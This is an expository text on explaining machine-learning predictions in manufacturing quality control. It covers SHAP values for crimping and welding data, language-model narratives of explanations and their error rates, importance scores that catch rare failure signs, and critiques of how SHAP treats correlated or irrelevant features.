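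Grouping readings by process step shortens the list and directs the operator to a place on the line. SHAP values are easy to group because a group's total is the sum of its members' values. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Enhancing System Understanding and Interpretability*, a study of simulated car crashes, introduces "System SHAP values" to combine the features that describe one engineering system. A station's total can be zero even when one reading adds 10 points and another subtracts 10, so the display should let the operator open the group and see both.

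SHAP values look exact even when the model is unsure. One remedy, which SHAP's guide to the waterfall plot recommends in passing, is to train the model repeatedly on bootstrap resamples, which are random samples drawn from the training data with replacement. If 20 such models estimate the housing's risk at between 45% and 55%, the operator can trust the estimate more than if they range from 5% to 90%. The SHAP values will also vary between models, and a reading that raises the risk in only half the models does not belong at the top of the list. Stating how often past flags were right also helps.

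### Explaining a force curve

A list of readings works badly when the data are a curve. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) presents a display for crimping, in which a press squeezes a metal terminal around the stripped end of a wire. A sensor records the force throughout the stroke. Conventional monitors compare features of this curve, such as the areas under parts of it, with limits that experts set by hand.

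The researchers recorded 1,617 force curves on a semi-automatic machine, using two wires of different thickness. Good connections produced 805 of the curves. The researchers deliberately made the other connections defective, 515 with one to three strands missing and 297 with insulation caught in the crimp. They cut each curve to the 500 points where the tool touched the terminal and trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

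The model correctly classified 95.9% of the 324 curves held back for testing. It raised false alarms for 6 of 161 good connections and missed 4 of 163 defective ones. The existing monitor had missed the same four. As in the foundry study, half of the test products were defective. On a line with 1% defects, the same error rates would produce nearly four false alarms for every defect caught.

An ordinary SHAP bar chart was of little use here. The nine most important points on the curve had values between 0.01 and 0.02, while the other 491 together accounted for 0.66. A single point on a force curve means little to an operator anyway. Hofmann and colleagues therefore divided the curve into the four phases of the stroke:

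- In centring, the tool touches the terminal and aligns it.
- In rolling in, the tool bends the sides of the terminal around the wire.
- In compression, it squeezes the terminal and the strands together, and the force peaks.
- In springback, the tool withdraws and the force drops.

The display shows the force curve inside a coloured band, with the predicted fault above it. The colours represent the average SHAP value in each phase of the stroke, so the operator can see at once which phase counted most in the prediction.

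Averaging SHAP values over each phase can understate the importance of longer phases. For missing strands, rolling in had the highest average SHAP value over the test curves, at 0.00196 per point, and compression was next at 0.00168. But rolling in covers 75 points and compression covers 195, so their totals are about 0.15 and 0.33. A display that used sums would have put compression first, and process experts agree with that order.

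To test the explanations, the researchers ran a selectivity analysis, which measures how much accuracy a model loses without certain features. They removed every combination of one, two or three phases in three ways, replacing the readings with zeros, replacing them with random values or deleting them. They trained a new model each time, 42 in all. Accuracy fell to 86.1% without compression. Removing any other single phase left it between 94.8% and 95.4%. With compression alone, it was still above 90%.

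These results support the emphasis on compression, but only indirectly. Each retrained model could use substitutes in the remaining data, so the analysis measures how much information a phase contains, not how much the original model relied on it. For example, springback had low SHAP values, and removing it alone barely reduced accuracy, but removing it along with compression reduced accuracy from 86.1% to about 80%. The two phases apparently share some information.

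The expert evaluation used only two process experts and one labelled curve for each fault. The experts independently rated each phase from 0 (no influence) to 3 (significant influence). For missing strands, both gave compression a 3, and they gave the rolling-in phase a 0 and a 1. For caught insulation, they gave rolling-in a 3 and a 2 but disagreed about compression, with scores of 3 and 1. The display also highlighted compression for both faults, but for caught insulation it gave some weight to springback and centring, which both experts had rated 0. Hofmann and colleagues judged the overall agreement good. Nobody tested whether operators make better decisions with the display, although researchers did run such an experiment with heatmaps at Siemens.

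### Before or after the weld?

Resistance spot welding also produces a curve for every joint. A welding gun clamps metal sheets together and passes a current through them until they melt at one spot. Sometimes molten metal bursts out (expulsion), and the resistance drops sharply. Researchers working with a German carmaker analysed 17,710 welds by six robots on a production line. They divided each resistance curve into 21 segments, summarized the first 20 with figures such as the highest and lowest resistance, and compared them with a reference curve for the same robot and materials.

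The researchers used a sudden drop in resistance to decide which welds to label as expulsions. They then trained one set of models on all the data on each weld, including its resistance curve, and another set on only what was known before welding began. The models with all the data were 99% to 100% accurate, and the most important feature in the SHAP beeswarm was how far the sixteenth segment of the resistance curve departed from the reference curve. This result is less impressive than it seems because the labels were also based on resistance, so the explanation mostly describes what an expulsion looks like.

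The best-ranked model without the curve, a set of boosted trees, was only 81% accurate, but its explanation came closer to something an engineer could use. The weld's position on the vehicle mattered most, followed by the number of welds since the robot's electrode tips were last dressed (cleaned and reshaped). In the beeswarm, high counts were on the side indicating a higher predicted risk of expulsion. An engineer trying to prevent expulsions needs this model, though an operator sorting finished welds can use the curve.

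### Putting SHAP values into sentences

Large language models can turn SHAP values into a short text, which might spare operators the plots. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for a robot that places screws in holes. The prototype stores the robot's data, the model's results and their explanations in a network of linked facts, and a language model retrieves what it needs from this network to answer a question. Twenty people with professional experience of AI, but no workers, rated answers written for developers and for workers. Ratings varied more for the answers written for workers, and scores for suitable length fell as the questions became more complex. The ratings don't measure how often such a system is wrong, because the researchers had checked the facts beforehand.

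Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured errors in explanations written by language models, although for predictions about credit, employment and education, not factories. They gave five models the SHAP values and feature values for 400 unfavourable predictions and asked for an explanation of the three most important features in each. They then checked whether each explanation gave the correct feature values, correctly stated whether each feature helped or hurt, and ranked the features correctly by importance.

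| Language model | Readings correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The two small models got the direction wrong for roughly one feature in four. A factory that wants to keep its data on its own computers may be limited to a model of about that size.

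In 86% of the wrong directions, the text presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, the prediction model treated one to five years of work experience as favourable in every case, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 texts because it associated longer experience with better outcomes. Language models also produced made-up reasons when all three top features were favourable and nothing in the input seemed to justify the decision. A factory with a low threshold would create the same situation whenever it flagged a part whose main SHAP values were negative, and the text could then lead an operator to adjust a machine that was working well.

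Automatic checking removes many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) found at least one error in 31 of 100 texts, each about four features, from the worst of four runs of a DeepSeek model. In the paper's system, a language model extracts the claims from each text, a simple program compares them with the SHAP values, and a language model rewrites the text if they disagree. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing both language-model steps, the number of faulty texts that the system detected fell from 30 to 3. Adding a step to improve the flow of the writing made the order of the features less accurate on four of the five datasets.

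A factory can also do without the language model. The image-explanation method in *MorphoSHAP* (2026) fills in fixed sentence templates, so the wording always matches the calculated values. For the sensor housing, a template could produce "Oven temperature, 188 °C, raised the estimated risk". The sign of the SHAP value alone would determine whether the sentence says "raised" or "lowered".

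## Why do standard importance rankings miss rare but useful warning signs?

SICK takes several thousand measurements of each product, too many for a quality engineer to plot one by one. The engineer needs a ranked list of features and may never look at those near the bottom. Most rankings use totals or averages over many products, which can push a rare but clear warning sign towards the bottom.

### What the usual scores measure

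Tree software can rank features using only its record of how it built the trees. XGBoost's *Python API Reference* defines five such scores:

- Weight is the number of splits, across all the trees, that use the feature.
- Gain is the average improvement in the model's fit to the training data from those splits.
- Cover is, roughly, the average number of training products that reach those splits.
- Total gain and total cover are the sums behind the two averages.

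Weight doesn't measure how much a split improves the predictions. A reading with one sharp limit may need only one split in each tree, while the trees can split many times on a reading with a gradual or noisy effect. Cover is highest for features used near the top of the trees, where nearly all products pass, and low for a feature that helps only after several other splits.

Gain comes closer to measuring usefulness, but it combines the size of an effect with the number of products affected. In a simple version based on squared error, a cut that divides N products into groups of n₁ and n₂, with failure rates p₁ and p₂, has a gain of

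(n₁ × n₂ / N) × (p₁ − p₂)²

A cut that isolates a few products therefore needs a much larger difference in failure rates to score as high as a cut near the middle of the range. Gini importance, another common score for trees, works similarly, measuring how well a feature's splits separate passed products from failed ones.

Permutation importance works with any model. As scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* explains, the software first measures the model's performance, s, on a table of products. It then shuffles one feature's values among the products, which breaks the link between that feature and the outcome, and measures the performance again. After K shuffles, with results s₁ to s_K, the feature's importance is

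s − (s₁ + … + s_K) / K

If performance is measured by accuracy, every product counts equally, so shuffling a feature that decides the flag for only 1% of products can lower accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

The mean absolute SHAP value combines the size of an effect and how common it is into one number, as Lundberg and colleagues point out. They trained a model of mortality on data from 14,407 people. Many medical tests had a modest average effect, but for a few people an abnormal result sharply raised the predicted risk. These rare effects always raised the risk, which they took to mean that there are many ways to die early and few ways to live unusually long. A mature production line is probably similar, since one bad reading can indicate a defect but no reading can make a product better than defect-free.

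### One product in a hundred

Ziekow and colleagues created an example to show how averages can distort a ranking. A manufacturer makes 10,000 products and measures two features, A and B, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Products with A below 0.8 have about a 20% chance of failing the final check, and those with B above 0.99 have about a 98% chance. About 16% of all products fail, so a product outside both ranges hardly ever fails.

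All seven standard scores in the study rank A first, but a rejection rule based on B would discard far fewer good products. Rejecting every product with A below 0.8 would discard 8,000 products, of which 6,400 are good. Rejecting every product with B above 0.99 would discard 100, of which 98 would have failed anyway.

| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 263 | 258 |
| Gain | 16.1 | 7.6 |
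| Cover | 946 | 676 |
| Total gain | 4,239 | 1,952 |
| Total cover | 248,901 | 174,524 |
| Gini importance | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Mean SHAP value | 0.87 | 0.03 |

All seven measures rank A above B, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because only four of them are separate measurements. The two totals are the averages multiplied by the weight, and the Gini figures are the gains rescaled to add up to 1. The features are almost level on weight. The widest gap is in the mean SHAP value, which is 29 times as high for A as for B.

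Under the squared-error formula, B's rarity reduces its gain. A cut at A = 0.8 divides the products into groups of 8,000 and 2,000 whose failure rates differ by about 20 percentage points, so its gain is 1,600 × 0.2² = 64. A cut at B = 0.99 separates 100 products from 9,900, and the failure rates differ by 82 points, so its gain is 99 × 0.82², or about 67. The two gains are nearly equal, even though a rejection based on B is almost always right and one based on A is usually wrong.

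### When a rejection rule pays for itself

Ziekow and colleagues judge a rule by its effect on costs. Suppose each true flag saves an amount s, because the company does not carry out the next production step on a product that would fail. Each false alarm costs an amount c, because the company discards a good product. If a rule produces TP true flags and FP false alarms, its net benefit is s × TP − c × FP. The benefit is positive if

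TP / FP > c / s

Products that the rule does not flag are left out of the calculation because nothing changes for them.

Suppose a false alarm costs €10 and a true flag saves €5. To save money, a rule then needs more than two true flags per false alarm. The rule based on B has 98 true flags and 2 false alarms, or 49 true flags per false alarm, and it saves 98 × 5 − 2 × 10 = €470. The rule based on A has 1,600 true flags and 6,400 false alarms, or 0.25 true flags per false alarm, and it loses 6,400 × 10 − 1,600 × 5 = €56,000.

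The rule based on B is more profitable than the rule based on A only if a false alarm costs more than about a quarter of what a true flag saves. At the 200-to-1 ratio that Greif and colleagues assumed for moulded parts, the rule based on A would save far more, but flagging every product would save slightly more still.

The standard scores also correctly reflect that nearly all the failures occur when A is below 0.8. If a low A causes these failures and engineers can raise it, doing so would prevent about 1,600 failures, while correcting B would prevent fewer than 100. Ranking A first therefore suits engineers who are looking for a process to change, as Senoner and colleagues were at Hitachi's semiconductor plant, but it is much less helpful to an engineer who can only tighten the limits at a test station.

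Ziekow and colleagues did not test permutation importance. The table shows it for a model that has learned the example's failure rates exactly and flags products with a risk above 50%, using three measures of performance. One of them, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed product has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half.

| Measure of performance | Original data | A shuffled | B shuffled |
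|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| Net benefit | €470 | €470 | −€750 |

A is the more important feature by AUC, which depends on how the model ranks all the products. But A has no importance by accuracy or net benefit, because it never changes which products the model flags. According to scikit-learn, the choice of measure can be critical when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Someone who wants to find profitable rejection rules with permutation importance should therefore measure performance in money.

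### Five scores that look for strong effects

Ziekow and colleagues proposed five scores for finding features that strongly affect the predictions for at least a few products. Below, φᵢ(x) is the SHAP value of feature i for product x, and it is positive if the feature raises the predicted risk of failure.

- Max SHAP is the largest φᵢ(x) among all the products.
- Max Main Effect is the feature's largest main effect, φᵢ(x) − Σ Φᵢⱼ(x), where the sum runs over every other feature j.
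- Range SHAP is the largest φᵢ(x) minus the smallest.
- Smoothed Range SHAP sorts the products by their reading for feature i and averages the SHAP values over a sliding window of W neighbouring products. It then subtracts the smallest average from the largest.
- Top-K SHAP is the average φᵢ(x) over the K products with the highest predicted risk.

All five rank B first in the constructed example. The published figures for Smoothed Range and Top-K are too large to be averages and appear to be sums over ten products, so the table shows them divided by ten.

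| Score | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Max SHAP | 0.71 | 7.59 |
| Max Main Effect | 0.67 | 4.48 |
| Range SHAP | 6.42 | 8.72 |
| Smoothed Range SHAP | 6.11 | 6.59 |
| Top-K SHAP (K = 10) | −2.00 | 7.59 |

If these values are in log-odds, as is usual for XGBoost, B multiplies the odds of failure by about 2,000 for the product it affects most, while A at most doubles them. B's lead is much smaller on the two range scores because those scores also include effects that lower the risk. A's SHAP values range from −5.71 to +0.71, since a reading above 0.8 is strong evidence that a product is good. A feature can therefore have a high range score without giving any useful warning of failure.

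Max Main Effect ranks readings highly when they work as a warning by themselves, which an engineer needs to set a single limit. It can miss defects that come from a combination of readings. In the sensor-housing example, oven temperature has a Max SHAP of 27 percentage points but a Max Main Effect of only 8, because most of its effect depends on humid air. Smoothed Range reduces the influence of interactions but doesn't remove it. The eight housings from a hot oven have SHAP values of +27 or +4 for temperature, which average 15.5. Ziekow and colleagues left the search for harmful combinations to future work.

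### The test at SICK

Ziekow and colleagues trained the model that predicts failures at step B from the readings at step A on 34% of their data, which covered about a year and several tens of thousands of products of one type. They kept XGBoost's default settings, adjusting only one to reflect the costs of false alarms and the savings from true flags on the line. They then ranked the features by the standard scores and by the new ones, with K set to 10 and W to 50.

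They drew a histogram of each leading feature's readings, shaded by error rate, to see which features were useful. Each bar's height shows how many products had readings in that interval, and its shade shows what share of them failed, from white for none to black for all. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a bar for a handful of products is still visible next to one for thousands.

Two features stood out. The study calls them columns 1593 and 379 to protect SICK's internal information. For each, few products failed within a normal interval of values, but the failure rate outside it was very high. An engineer could turn either pattern into a rule to reject products whose value is above one limit or below another. Other features had similar patterns, but with lower failure rates outside the normal interval or fewer products there.

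The table shows where each score ranked these two columns and a serial number. A dash means the feature was not in the top ten.

| Score | Column 1593 | Column 379 | Serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean SHAP value | 4 | – | 1 |
| Cover | – | – | – |
| Gain | 5 | – | 8 |
| Total gain | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Weight | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Max Main Effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Max SHAP | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Range SHAP | 2 | 3 | 1 |
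| Smoothed Range SHAP | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Top-K SHAP | 1 | – | 3 |

Max Main Effect and Max SHAP both ranked the two useful columns in the top two, and Ziekow and colleagues consider these scores the most promising. The new scores helped most with column 379, which three of the five standard scores left out of the top ten. Most standard scores already ranked column 1593 in the top five. Weight, the crudest standard score, ranked the two columns third and fourth, so an engineer checking its top four features would have found both.

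Top-K missed column 379. The score relies on the products with the highest predicted risk being at risk for similar reasons, and Ziekow and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true. If column 1593 explains most of the ten riskiest predictions, a warning sign that affects a few other products will have a low average. They suggest first grouping the riskiest products by their explanations, so that each kind of failure has its own list.

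### A serial number at the top of the list

The feature that ranked first on five of the ten scores was an identifier rather than a measurement. It rose roughly in production order, like a serial number. Its shaded histogram showed no clear relation to failures. A scatter plot of its SHAP values showed strong effects for some products, but products with almost the same identifier could have very different SHAP values, which suggests that the identifier interacts with other features.

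Decision trees can easily find useful splits in a column of serial numbers. Two splits are enough to isolate any stretch of production, and a column with tens of thousands of serial numbers has tens of thousands of places to split, compared with one for a yes-or-no feature. According to scikit-learn's documentation, importance scores based on how well splits separate the outcomes are strongly biased towards features with many distinct values.

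The serial number does not help predict new failures. New products have higher numbers than those in the training data, so they all fall on the same side of every cut. Permutation importance would show this if the data scientist calculated it on later products, because shuffling their serial numbers would not change any predictions.

A serial number can still help engineers understand past failures. Ziekow and colleagues took its high rank as a hint that production had problems in certain periods. The number can stand in for a change that the test readings did not record, such as a new batch of material, even though it does not cause defects itself. An engineer can look for periods with high SHAP values and then check what happened on the line. A domain expert would remove the serial number column from a model that will flag new products.

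### How strong is the evidence?

Ziekow and colleagues used two target features to judge the new scores, but those scores had influenced which features they chose. They show histograms only for features that reached the top three on at least one score, and Column 379 did so on four of the new scores and none of the standard ones. They would not have shown a useful feature that every score ranked low.

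A direct search would have been a more independent test. Because the goal is a simple limit on one reading, a computer could try every possible limit on each of the roughly 100 test parameters and calculate the net benefit, without a machine-learning model. The study does not include this comparison, and such a search might have found both columns.

The pattern in column 379 also rests on few failures, which the study reports without giving a number. Suppose five products fall outside a limit and all five fail. This would happen about one time in twenty even if the true failure rate there were only 55%. With the invented prices of €10 and €5, a rule needs a failure rate above 67% to pay for itself, so five failures out of five would not be convincing evidence that the rule does. The evidence is weaker still if the engineer chose the limit after seeing which products failed.

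Max SHAP and a beeswarm plot sorted by the largest values are both sensitive to outliers. Ziekow and colleagues suggest using a high quantile instead of the maximum. In the constructed example, where B gives a warning for only 1% of the products, the 99.5th percentile of its SHAP values would capture the effect, but the 95th would not.

Another weakness is that the researchers calculated the rankings on the training data, where the trees may have fitted coincidences. They reply that the model was meant to point engineers to something worth investigating, possibly only in retrospect, and that engineers can judge a finding by what they know about the product. They also argue that a strong effect on a few products is more useful than a weak effect on many, because it suggests a clear action. This is a reasonable defence of using the ranking to start an investigation, but it doesn't extend to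 setting a new rejection limit, which needs to work on future products.

The model was trained on the first 34% of the period, so SICK could have acted on its findings before making the remaining products. Ziekow and colleagues report that the patterns still held in the later data, which is the study's best evidence that the two columns were more than coincidences. However, they present this evidence only as shaded histograms, with the numbers left off the axes for confidentiality. Readers cannot count the true flags and false alarms, so they cannot apply the study's own cost test to either column.

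### How the group used the scores afterwards

A lightly revised version of the study, with the same results, appeared in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021*, a volume of conference papers (Schäfer and Quint, 2021). The revision mentions early work, in an unpublished master's thesis, on small decision trees that describe only the part of the data where failures are easy to predict. Such a tree could give an engineer a rule based on two or three readings.

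The group also built PREFERML, a tool that lets quality engineers analyse failures without a data scientist. *Results from using an Automl Tool for Error Analysis in Manufacturing*, by Gerling, Kamper and colleagues, describes how the tool trains XGBoost to maximize business value and then ranks the features by several scores, including Max Main Effect and the older gain and total gain. The engineer goes through the plots for each feature in order of importance. Gerling, Ziekow and colleagues (2022) also used a cost-based metric to compare algorithms in *Comparison of algorithms for error prediction in manufacturing with automl*.

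A ranking only tells the engineer which features to look at, so the plots used to examine those features matter too. In early 2021, Gerling, Seiffer and colleagues showed 15 kinds of plot to four quality engineers and ten other people, mostly students, for *Evaluation of Visualization Concepts for Explainable Machine Learning Methods*. The plots used artificial data on 1,000 products, 97 of them defective. Three of the four engineers named SHAP's beeswarm plot among the least helpful. Three chose a plain scatter plot of readings over time, with failed products in red, as one of the best, because it also shows when the process changed. The engineers found a shaded histogram simple and clear, although some of the other participants did not understand its logarithmic axis.

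Gerling and colleagues suggest starting with a bar chart of feature importance, then using the histogram to find the range in which products fail and the scatter plot to see when the failures occurred. The interviews did not test this sequence. The bar chart shown in the interviews ranked features by total gain, the score that had ranked column 379 ninth at SICK.

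## When does a correctly computed SHAP value mislead?

A correctly computed SHAP value can still mislead an engineer about a flagged product. One cause is that factory readings are often correlated, and the credit each one receives then depends on how the calculation fills in the features it treats as unknown.

### Two thermocouples in one oven

Suppose an oven has two thermocouples (temperature sensors) that always show the same reading. A model adds one point to a product's risk score for each degree the first thermocouple reads above normal, and does not use the second. Both now read 3 degrees above normal, so the score rises from its base value of 0 to 3.

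SHAP software usually fills in unknown features from the background data. When only the second thermocouple's reading is given, the software takes the first one's from background products, whose average reading is normal, so the estimate stays at 0. The estimate rises to 3 only when the first reading is given, so the first thermocouple gets 3 points and the second gets 0.

The alternative is to fill in the unknown values with ones that are likely given the known values. If the second thermocouple reads 3 degrees above normal, the first must too, so the estimate immediately rises to 3. Whichever reading becomes known first gets all 3 points and the other gets none, so each thermocouple gets 1.5 on average.

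*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls the first method interventional and the second observational, though many writers call the second one conditional. The paper describes the first method as true to the model. The predictions would change if the first thermocouple broke but not if the second did, which matches the credits of 3 and 0. The second method is true to the data, because either thermocouple gives the same information about the oven.

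According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend filling in from background data for almost all uses, because the conditional method treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional method for risk management, because filling in from background data tests the model on combinations of values that never occur.

Critics of the conditional method mainly object that it credits features the model does not use. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but when they included it in the explanation, the conditional method still gave it credit because it is correlated with the features in the model. This can be useful, for example for checking whether a model relies indirectly on something its designers excluded.

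Filling in from background data has the opposite problem, which a second model for the oven makes clear. Suppose the new model multiplies the first thermocouple's deviation from normal by 10 and subtracts 9 times the second one's. The two readings are always equal, so this model gives every real product the same score as the old one. For a model that is a weighted sum of its features, the background method gives each feature

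φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its reading and μᵢ its average. The thermocouples now get 10 × 3 = 30 points and −9 × 3 = −27 points. These values correctly describe what the model would do if only one reading changed, but that never happens unless a thermocouple fails. An operator would see one sensor raising the risk sharply and its twin lowering it almost as much. The conditional method still gives each thermocouple 1.5 points.

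Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested this in two settings. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. They ranked each borrower's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the background method's ranking. For this kind of model, that result was guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly the feature's SHAP value.

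The second setting used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model trained on this data tends to use one feature from each correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional method ranked more of the 40 genes near the top because it shared credit with genes the model had ignored.

A data scientist who wants to know why a model flagged a part needs the background method, as the loan applicant does. An engineer who wants a list of process steps worth investigating is closer to the biologist.

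### Three answers for one housing

The choice also matters when the correlation is weaker. In the sensor-housing example, 20 of the 100 background housings went through in humid air, compared with 4 of the 8 from a hot oven. Filling in unknown values from all the background housings ignores this correlation. The conditional method uses only the housings that match the known values. When the temperature is known, the average risk over the 8 hot housings is 25%. When only the humidity is known, the average over the 20 humid ones is 10%. The table compares the resulting SHAP values, in percentage points, with the two earlier explanations of the same flag.

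| Source of the unknown readings | Temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| All background housings | 27 | 21 |
| Counts stored in a tree that splits on humidity first | 24 | 24 |
| Only background housings that match the known readings | 31.5 | 16.5 |

Each row of the table sums to 48 points and is exact. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP's values are exact for one particular way of filling in the left-out features. The engineer therefore can't tell from the word "exact" in a software manual which row is on the screen.

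The conditional method is harder to use on a real production line. With dozens of finely graded readings, probably no background product will match the flagged one, so the software has to estimate how the readings vary together. Chen and colleagues assumed that they follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. If the readings don't fit that distribution well, the explanation will be poor.

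Even when features are uncorrelated, changing the background data can reverse the sign of a SHAP value. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), a model's output is the first feature minus the square of the second, and the second feature is 4. The second feature's SHAP value is its average square in the background data minus 16. If the background values are spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average square is 13 and the SHAP value is −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is +12. Raising the second feature above 4 would lower the output in both cases, so a positive SHAP value does not mean that a higher reading would raise the prediction.

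### A cause at the start of the chain

Correlated readings are often successive steps in one chain of causes. Suppose humidity in the assembly hall affects the moisture in a sealant, the moisture affects the volume of voids in the finished seal, and the voids affect how fast the seal leaks. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, analyse a chain with this structure:

- moisture = humidity + random variation
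- voids = moisture + random variation
- leak rate = voids + random variation

Humidity has a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely values spread around their average. Each later step adds independent variation with a variance of 1, so the leak rate has a variance of 4. Humidity alone can explain 1 unit of that variance, moisture alone 2 and voids alone 3. The three readings together also explain 3, because humidity and moisture add no information about the leak rate once the voids are known.

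Shapley's formula can divide these 3 units among the readings. The table shows how much each reading adds in each order.

| Order | Humidity | Moisture | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity, moisture, voids | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Humidity, voids, moisture | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Moisture, humidity, voids | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Moisture, voids, humidity | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Voids, humidity, moisture | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Voids, moisture, humidity | 0 | 0 | 3 |
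| **Average** | **1/3** | **5/6** | **11/6** |

The last reading, the void measurement, gets 61% of the credit and the first gets 11%. But each stage adds one of the three units of variation, so an engineer who traced the variation to its source would give each stage a third. The void measurement gets more than a third because it also includes the effects of the two earlier stages.

These shares describe predictions over all products, but the effect is clearer for a single product. Suppose the hall was 3 units more humid than normal and nothing unusual happened afterwards, so moisture and voids are also 3 units above normal. The best model predicts the leak rate from the voids alone. With background data, the voids therefore get all 3 points. With the conditional method, any one of the three readings is enough to predict the whole rise, so each gets 1 point. The humidity caused the whole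 rise, but neither method gives it all 3 points because neither uses information about which reading causes which.

Zheng and Raskutti object to the Shapley shares for a different reason. They want to find the features necessary for a prediction, but the shares also credit humidity and moisture, which are redundant. Their method replaces the average over orders with the minimum, which is 0 for humidity, 0 for moisture and 1 for voids. This is a good way to decide which sensors a model requires, but it would be a bad way to look for the cause of a leak, since it discards the two steps where an engineer could prevent the voids.

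The disagreement is partly about what "irrelevant" means. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings, and humidity in this chain is irrelevant under some of them but not others.

| Meaning of "irrelevant" | Is humidity irrelevant? |
|---|---|
| Functional: the model's output never depends on it | Yes |
| Conditional: it adds no information once the other readings are known | Yes |
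| Predictive: the best possible predictions are as good without it | Yes |
| Marginal: it has no statistical relation to the leak rate | No |
| Causal: changing it would not change the leak rate | No |

Raskutti and colleagues treat these as separate questions rather than competing estimates of the same quantity. Production data alone may not be enough to answer the causal question, which can require a test on the production line.

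### A score of zero for the deciding feature

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows a more basic problem, which does not depend on correlation. A feature that decides the model's output can have a SHAP value of zero, while a feature that makes no difference to that output can have a nonzero one.

One of their examples has two features, each with two values. In a factory version of it, a model predicts how far a part's thickness will be from its target, in hundredths of a millimetre. If a clamp is closed, the prediction is 1. If the clamp is open, the prediction is −0.5 at low pressure and 1.5 at high pressure. All four combinations are equally common. The part to explain was made with the clamp closed and at high pressure, so its prediction is 1.

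| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Clamp | 1 |
| Pressure | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The estimate rises by 0.25 if the clamp's state becomes known first and falls by 0.25 if it becomes known second, so the clamp's SHAP value is the average, 0. The pressure adds 0.5 if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. But while the clamp is closed, the pressure has no effect on the prediction, and opening the clamp always changes it.

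Létoffé and colleagues define relevance logically. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Here the only such set contains just the clamp, so the clamp is relevant and the pressure is not.

Their repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes what a coalition is worth:

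v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The clamp alone is worth 1, the pressure alone 0, and both together 1. Whichever comes first, the clamp adds 1 and the pressure adds 0, so the new scores are 1 and 0. In general, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant by their definition.

The new scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they do not show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk, or by how many points. They are also hard to calculate for complex models, because the software has to check whether any combination of the other features could change the output. A tool called nuSHAP avoids this difficulty by checking only a sample of products, so it can miss a combination that is absent from the sample.

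Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.84 for decision trees, but only between 0.05 and 0.43 for boosted trees. The two definitions therefore often produce different rankings in practice, though the comparison doesn't show which ranking serves an engineer better.

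### How serious is the zero-score problem?

The clamp example needs a precise balance of numbers, but similar failures also occur in published decision trees. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines every possible combination of feature values in two such trees, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. In 151 of 768 combinations (20%) for the first tree and 82 of 486 (17%) for the second, at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one.

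Relevant features with a SHAP value of exactly zero were much rarer, with only two cases reported in the medical tree. In both, the feature was hardly decisive, because it belonged to just one of the four sets of features that could guarantee the diagnosis, and that set needed three other features as well. The calculations treated every combination of feature values as equally common, including some that may never occur in a real patient. Misleading SHAP values could be more or less common on a production line.

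Huang and Marques-Silva also answer the objection that SHAP values and logical relevance measure different things. They reply that no sensible definition of importance could give the deciding feature a score of zero and an irrelevant feature the top score. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's promise that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets no credit.

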